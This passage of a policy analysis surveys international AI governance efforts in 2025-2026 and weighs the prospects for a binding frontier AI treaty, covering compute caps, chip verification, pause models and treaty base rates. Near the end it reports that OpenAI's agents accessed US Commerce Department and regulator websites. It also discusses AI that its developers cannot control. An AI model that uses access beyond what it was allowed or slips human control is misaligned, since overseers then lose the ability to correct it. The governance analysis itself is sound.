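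This is normal for a treaty of this kind. Its members agree to create an organisation and run it together, and that agreement can be binding without restricting AI. The treaty should therefore not count as evidence that 29 countries have accepted binding rules on AI.

States could set up an AI organisation first and agree on rules later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, eleven years before states adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it the task of checking that treaty members without nuclear weapons did not build them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency from the start. An AI organisation without the United States would have no way to inspect American AI companies.

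### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and weakening democratic institutions. António Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a network to help countries build expertise at the meeting. The dialogue, the report and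 these initiatives create no legal duties.

Hickok and colleagues see the panel and the dialogue as signs of growing international agreement, but the American vote suggests less agreement than they describe. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed such a panel.

Scientific advice has helped to start treaty talks before. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention that December. The climate panel has two advantages that the AI panel lacks. The United States helped to set up the climate panel, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown.

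### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Germany and the EU did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

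Few of the signatory countries have a leading AI developer, but two of the largest American developers made promises that the US government did not. The declaration therefore covers more AI development through companies than through governments.

Some of the promises are specific. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers will keep the means to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which goes further than the Council of Europe convention. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers.

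Other passages require little. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing now could probably continue to do so. Developers also promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing of companies in countries without such standards.

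The developers only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The wording may be mild because several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, depend on open models. The governments and companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reporting.

### The US-China dialogue

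During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their teams had discussed AI at trade talks just before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Each government announced the deal in its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese one calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name.

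Neither statement limits what either country may develop. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, less than two months before they concluded the partial test ban. The hotline agreement had no rules about weapons either.

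The next round of the dialogue was due in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Chinese negotiators wanted from it. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would bring the arrangement closer to a real obligation. The commentary also called for other countries to have more of a say.

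American aims were similar but softer. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks prepared for 10 November, expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The content of the guardrails is unclear. Trump said the two had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. Shortly before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

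It is also uncertain whether the dialogue itself took place in November. BigGo Finance mentions only the leaders' meeting. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. In it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them.

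### The call led by Finland and Norway

Press accounts differ on how much the Finnish and Norwegian leaders asked for in September 2026. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes their statement as a call for binding international government oversight of frontier AI, but the statement's wording is weaker than that.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

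The words "treaty" and "binding" do not appear. The only mandatory element is the testing, which comes under protocols that companies are to write, so it is unclear who would enforce it. But the third request is more ambitious than it looks, because an institution that could verify what happens inside AI companies would need access to them, and governments would probably have to grant that access by treaty.

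The leaders of 20 countries, or in a few cases their foreign ministers, signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Five of the 20 also signed the Paris Declaration, so 24 governments have endorsed at least one of the two texts.

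### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that a "Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" under the UN was one of the options governments should look at. This was an invitation to consider a treaty, not a formal proposal for one. Garekar's report of the speech mentions no draft text or timetable.

Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, because of the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for the companies. In the speech, he instead called for rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA. The ITU mainly sets technical standards, while the IAEA sends inspectors,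 so governments that like the idea may have different bodies in mind.

At the same session the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

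The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, so a compact among all its members would have far better coverage than the Paris Declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of those governments could weaken the compact. It also issues declarations rather than treaties, so the compact would most likely be voluntary.

Britain has not passed a general law on AI either. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first. One drawback of this order is that British diplomats would be asking other governments to accept independent checks that British law does not yet require.

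### Where governments stand on binding rules

**The United States** has opposed international control of AI in general terms. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later Trump agreed to the incident channel with China but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

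Some American statements since then have been more open. Bessent expected the two countries to take up new areas of risk as the technology advanced, and the Shenzhen meeting produced at least the phrase "minimum guardrails". So far the administration has shown this openness only in direct talks with Beijing, where it can choose the subjects and no majority can outvote it. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention, but the current administration has shown no sign of seeking ratification.

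**China** supports international institutions for AI and is building one. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions at the UN on an institution to govern AI, and opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that China also values direct talks with the United States.

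China has supported an institution but has not offered to accept any particular restriction on its own frontier models. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan thinks the Chinese government is determined not to miss this technological revolution as China missed the industrial one. If so, China would be unlikely to accept a rule that preserved the current American lead. It might accept one that bound both countries equally, but nobody has yet proposed such a rule to China.

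**The European Union** is the only one of these powers to have ratified an international treaty on AI. When the Commission signed the convention in 2024, von der Leyen wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews. The EU will carry out the convention largely through this existing law, so joining required little change, which makes it a clear case of the selection problem. That, and the prospect of other parties moving closer to European rules, explains much of the EU's enthusiasm.

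The EU has been less clear about binding limits on frontier AI worldwide. Von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which only asks governments to explore an institution. France signed the Paris Declaration but not the call, while Germany did the reverse.

**Developing countries** have no single position, but they raise access to the technology in nearly all their statements. In July 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI expertise. A year later the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressed each country's right to develop and regulate the technology.

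African countries have joined rival initiatives. Ten helped to found the Shanghai organisation. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Sierra Leone signed in Paris. A treaty that only restricted frontier models would offer most of these governments little, since they have no such models. They would probably ask for technology and a share of the benefits, as they did in the high seas talks.

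## What the record implies for a binding AI treaty

Researchers, rather than governments, have written the most detailed drafts of a treaty on frontier AI. They disagree about how much to forbid, but most want a limit on training powerful models, some way to check compliance, and both the United States and China as members.

### What the drafts would require

The limit is usually on computing, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is only a rough guide to danger, but models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention and proposes a limit of 10²¹ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,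 Martin and Barten, 2025) describes other proposals with limits of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The highest of these four limits is 10,000 times the lowest, so researchers are far from agreeing on where the danger starts.

The most complete proposed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

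Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban.

That margin would shrink as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a model that once took two years to train on 16 chips would take nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier models more capable.

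A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system, and each country would have a veto. Surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on inspectors at declared sites, whistleblowers and each country's spies. That may be realistic, since neither government would be likely to accept an inspection it could not refuse. But the checks would be weakest at undeclared sites, where suspicion would be greatest.

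Penalties would begin with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those in countries that never joined. A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The drafters acknowledge finding little precedent for this rule.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic, "conditional" treaty. Companies could train models above a threshold as long as public AI safety institutes, like the one Britain set up in 2023, accepted the risk. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the company pause. Testing is the weak point. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and an institute that answers to a government trying to win an AI race might be slow to call for a pause.

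The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a third plan, Plan A, in *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways each side could be sure of stopping the other if the deal collapsed. Each could hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the Americans could build their new data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese could build theirs in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

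| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A pause if public auditors find the risk unacceptable | A pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| Verification | Declared chips, resident inspectors, intelligence | Audits, chip tracking, inspections | Declared chips, audited data centres, open research |
| Members | United States and China lead, all states invited | Must include the United States and China | United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries |
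| Penalties | Sanctions, then force | Left to each government | Loss of new data centres if the deal fails |

### Whether inspectors could catch a breach

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it easier to find than most kinds of research. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. According to the interview on Plan A, about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

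The other 1 per cent could still matter. For every 10 million H100s in the world, it comes to 100,000, enough for a very large data centre if someone managed to collect them. Supporters of Plan A reply that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but a secret project could more easily overtake them during a pause.

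Researchers have made progress on the technical side of verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five thousandths of a second must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The paper suggests testing such methods on export controls first, where they would be useful now, and applying them to international agreements later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that neither side has to take on trust.

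Most of this work defers the hardest problems. The fingerprinting method does not address undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce limits, covers only technical feasibility, leaving out consumer graphics chips as well as legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents chemical weapons inspectors as a useful model, since they monitor the ingredients of weapons much as AI inspectors would monitor chips. It also warns that rules for cloud providers would not cover companies that run their own machines.

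Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies two advantages for inspectors: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people who can do this is probably in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview that many people. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a government that wanted to cheat would need fewer people who might reveal the violation.

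*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long a verified pause could last. Two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, which gives the leader time to discover the breach and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the same secret work would take less than six months.

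A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months Plan A's pause would last, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that a pause treaty should limit how many chips countries add as well as how they use them.

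### A UN framework convention

Governments could pursue a binding treaty by four main routes. Singapore has raised one of them, a framework convention negotiated at the UN like those on climate and tobacco. Limits on training would probably come in a later protocol.

The risk is that a major power would refuse the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto. Villalobos and Maas, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, propose reducing this risk by listing the planned protocols in the framework itself, with a timetable for negotiating them. They would also settle the verification system at the start. Their approach follows the more successful tobacco model, but governments that dislike limits would have a reason to resist it.

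The bigger problem is how long treaties take. The Kyoto Protocol's limits took legal effect just over 14 years after the mandate to negotiate the climate convention. If an AI framework convention received its mandate in early 2027 and moved at the same speed, binding limits would follow in 2041.

On the other hand, a UN treaty could offer benefits to countries without frontier models. Garekar reports that Singapore's foreign minister wants any lasting arrangement to give every state "a meaningful stake". Villalobos and Maas suggest offering market access and a share of AI's benefits. A similar bargain made the high seas treaty possible, but no two countries carried out most of the activity that treaty covers, as the United States and China do with frontier AI.

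### An American-Chinese agreement that others join

The MIRI draft and Plan A both start with the United States and China. The closest parallels are from the Cold War. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the partial test ban in 1963, and more than 100 other countries joined it. The two superpowers also settled most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other countries accepted it.

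Kravik doubts that two governments can still lead the world in this way. AI may be an exception, because so few countries could build a frontier model if the United States and China both stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to reach the level at which those two had stopped. A bilateral deal would therefore have a large immediate benefit and leave some time to bring in other countries.

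The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear arsenals, but the MIRI draft would stop the leaders in AI, the United States and China, as well as everyone else. Nobody has persuaded either government to accept that. For other countries, the draft might be a worse bargain than the nuclear treaty, because the United States and China could amend it by themselves while the rest could only recommend changes. France, India or Britain would be unlikely to sign without a seat on the council, and every new seat would come with a veto.

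Bilateral treaties can also be slow. Scher and colleagues point out that START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, followed nine years of intermittent talks. It had the kind of inspections an AI treaty would need, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a much smaller commitment, but it is the only existing AI arrangement limited to the United States and China.

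### A treaty among willing states

Governments that want limits could go ahead without the United States and China. They did so with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, agreeing treaties quickly but without any great power. A ban among countries that do no frontier training would cover very little of the world's frontier training. In practice, it would mainly stop companies from moving to those countries to escape rules elsewhere.

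The supply chain is one feature of AI that could make such a treaty more useful than the weapons bans. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Their governments could in principle refuse to supply anyone who broke the limits, but South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, China is building its own chip industry, and the chips already sold would keep working.

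The other is trade. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify whether countries meet safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the others. This resembles the Cartagena Protocol, under which American seed companies have to follow rules their government never accepted. The plan could work for models that companies want to sell in Europe or Japan, but it would do little about a model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratories, which may be where the greatest danger lies.

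### Widening an existing convention

Members of an existing treaty could add a protocol or amendment on frontier AI without creating new institutions. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent. Its members repeatedly extended it to more chemicals, and almost every country accepted the changes. They already agreed on the aim, a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were available or on the way. The London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering lacked this momentum and is still not in force after 13 years.

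None of the existing treaties is a good fit for frontier AI:

- The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and most research, has no Chinese signature and is not yet in force.
- The convention on conventional weapons includes all three great powers, but it decides by consensus and covers only armed conflict.
- The new AI organisation in Shanghai does not include the United States.
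- The planned protocol to the cybercrime convention concerns what criminals do with AI, not what companies build.

States would also have to ratify a protocol separately, so this route saves some drafting but not the work of getting consent. It seems best suited to modest duties. For example, European governments, Canada and Japan could add mandatory testing and incident reporting to the Council of Europe convention once it takes effect.

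### A base rate and its limits

One way to estimate the chances of an AI treaty is to count how often similar attempts have succeeded. The list below includes proposals since 1991 that reached an intergovernmental forum and sought to bind states worldwide on a weapon or military technology. "Main holders" are the states with most of the technology. They count as having joined if the treaty came to bind them, even if it has since ended.

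| Attempt | Adopted | Main holders joined |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1992) | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests (1996) | Yes | No |
| Landmines (1997) | Yes | No |
| Inspections for biological weapons (1995–2001) | No | No |
| Material for nuclear weapons (mandate in 1995) | No | No |
| Weapons in space (draft in 2008) | No | No |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Yes | No |
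| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons (since 2013) | No | No |

(The United States rejected the draft on biological weapons inspections in 2001. Talks on the material for nuclear weapons have never properly begun, because the Conference on Disarmament needs consensus and Pakistan has objected.)

States adopted six of the ten, and the main holders joined two. If an AI treaty were typical of this group, governments would more likely than not adopt it, but the United States and China would probably stay out.

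Reasonable people could draw up a different list, and the rates would change.

| Cases counted | Adopted | Main holders joined |
|---|---|---|
| The ten above | 60% | 20% |
| Without chemical weapons, mostly negotiated before 1991 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Without landmines and cluster munitions, which are cheap and simple | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Only attempts that included inspections | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
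| Adding modified organisms, cloning and marine geoengineering | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Adding the revised mine rules of 1996 and the failed cluster munitions protocol of 2011 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Adding the American-Russian nuclear treaties of 1993, 2002 and 2010 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

The share that the main holders joined ranges from 11 to 31 per cent. It falls to zero if the list omits both chemical weapons and blinding lasers, on the grounds that no army yet relied on the lasers. The bilateral treaties raise it because both holders agreed to negotiate before the talks began. (The 1993 treaty never took effect, so it counts as adopted but not joined. The other two count as joined, although neither is still in force.)

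Even with an agreed list, ten cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance were 50 per cent, ten independent attempts would still produce two successes or fewer about 5 per cent of the time. If the true chance were 5 per cent, they would produce two or more about 9 per cent of the time. The record therefore does not firmly rule out either figure. Nor were the attempts independent, since the same few governments decided most of them, often in the same forum. The record also omits ideas that never reached a forum, which makes the success rate look higher than it is.

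None of these cases involved asking the leading powers to stop a large and growing civilian industry, which is an important difference from AI. The Montreal Protocol is the nearest example, but it dates from 1987, and industry could switch to other chemicals, whereas a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute.

### Treaty speeds and AI forecasts

Suppose governments agreed in January 2027 to negotiate an AI treaty, which is optimistic. At the median speed of recent treaties, they would adopt it in early 2030 and it would take effect in late 2031. At the speed of the landmine convention, it would take effect in mid-2029.

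The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, even the fastest treaty would probably come too late to prevent this, as would Plan A, in which the two governments do not reach their deal until 2029.

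Others expect much slower progress. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same month (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. On that forecast, a treaty negotiated at the median speed would be in force eight or nine years earlier, and there might be time for a framework convention and one protocol. But Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert, would happen before 2029. That is a high probability for an event that would come before almost any treaty could.

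Forecasts also change faster than diplomats work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the previous forecast, moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer again. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in an earlier interview with Patel, discussed why human-level AI might take another three decades. Delegates' idea of the deadline would probably change during the negotiations.

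Slow negotiation also weakens a fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations set at the start of a five-year negotiation would, by the end, allow models as capable as those that once needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change after that would require approval from both Washington and Beijing. Shipping regulators use similar but slower methods, and some such procedure seems essential.

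### Why AI might be easier than the record suggests

The supporters' best argument is that the United States and China could both lose from a race, whoever wins it. Secretly building a better missile gives a country an advantage, but a country that secretly builds an AI it cannot control may be the first to suffer. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to comply that did not depend on trusting the other. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade them, since no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station.

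The number of countries and companies involved is also small. Gan cites earlier research showing that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. The limit would apply to expensive physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

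Waiting could make all of this harder. Today's drafts mainly control training. Once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive checks. Governments that expect a race may also build secret data centres. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent work on international rules.

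Accidents can speed up diplomacy. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it. But the convention only requires countries to tell each other about accidents, and places no limits on reactors.

The AI incidents of 2026 have so far produced even less. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* how OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. A few days later, leading AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A more harmful incident might change minds, but it would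 have to frighten both the Chinese and US governments.

### Why it might be harder

Sceptics of a treaty can dispute the danger it is meant to address. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. To refuse a treaty, a government only has to think that the danger is smaller than the danger of falling behind, or that its own engineers will manage it. At least one side would then lack the shared fear that supporters count on.

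The commercial stakes are another obstacle. Companies with frontier models would lobby against ratification in the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty. The American armed forces lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but giving up the next generation of AI would affect software, medicine, finance and defence.

Inspections create a further problem, even if the technology works. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. Inspectors who can tell what a cluster is doing may also learn about military projects and trade secrets. Gan's model counts only the money spent on monitoring, not these security risks, so real agreements might fail sooner than the model predicts. Giving a rival control of kill switches would make the problem worse, since it could use them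 as a weapon.

A treaty could also do harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would delay useful AI, surrender the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the risks of an AI race. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is well under 1 per cent could accept all their technical arguments and still oppose the treaty.

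Klein and Patrick expect competition between countries and slow ratification to rule out a treaty for some years. They would build on the many existing AI bodies and voluntary agreements, which they think could lead to binding rules later. Scholefield and colleagues also set out this case. Voluntary rules did become binding for fishing ports, where governments already wanted the same thing, but not for space debris, where some governments accepted guidelines only because they were voluntary. The White House commitment looks more like the debris guidelines, since it gives no public body the power to enforce it.
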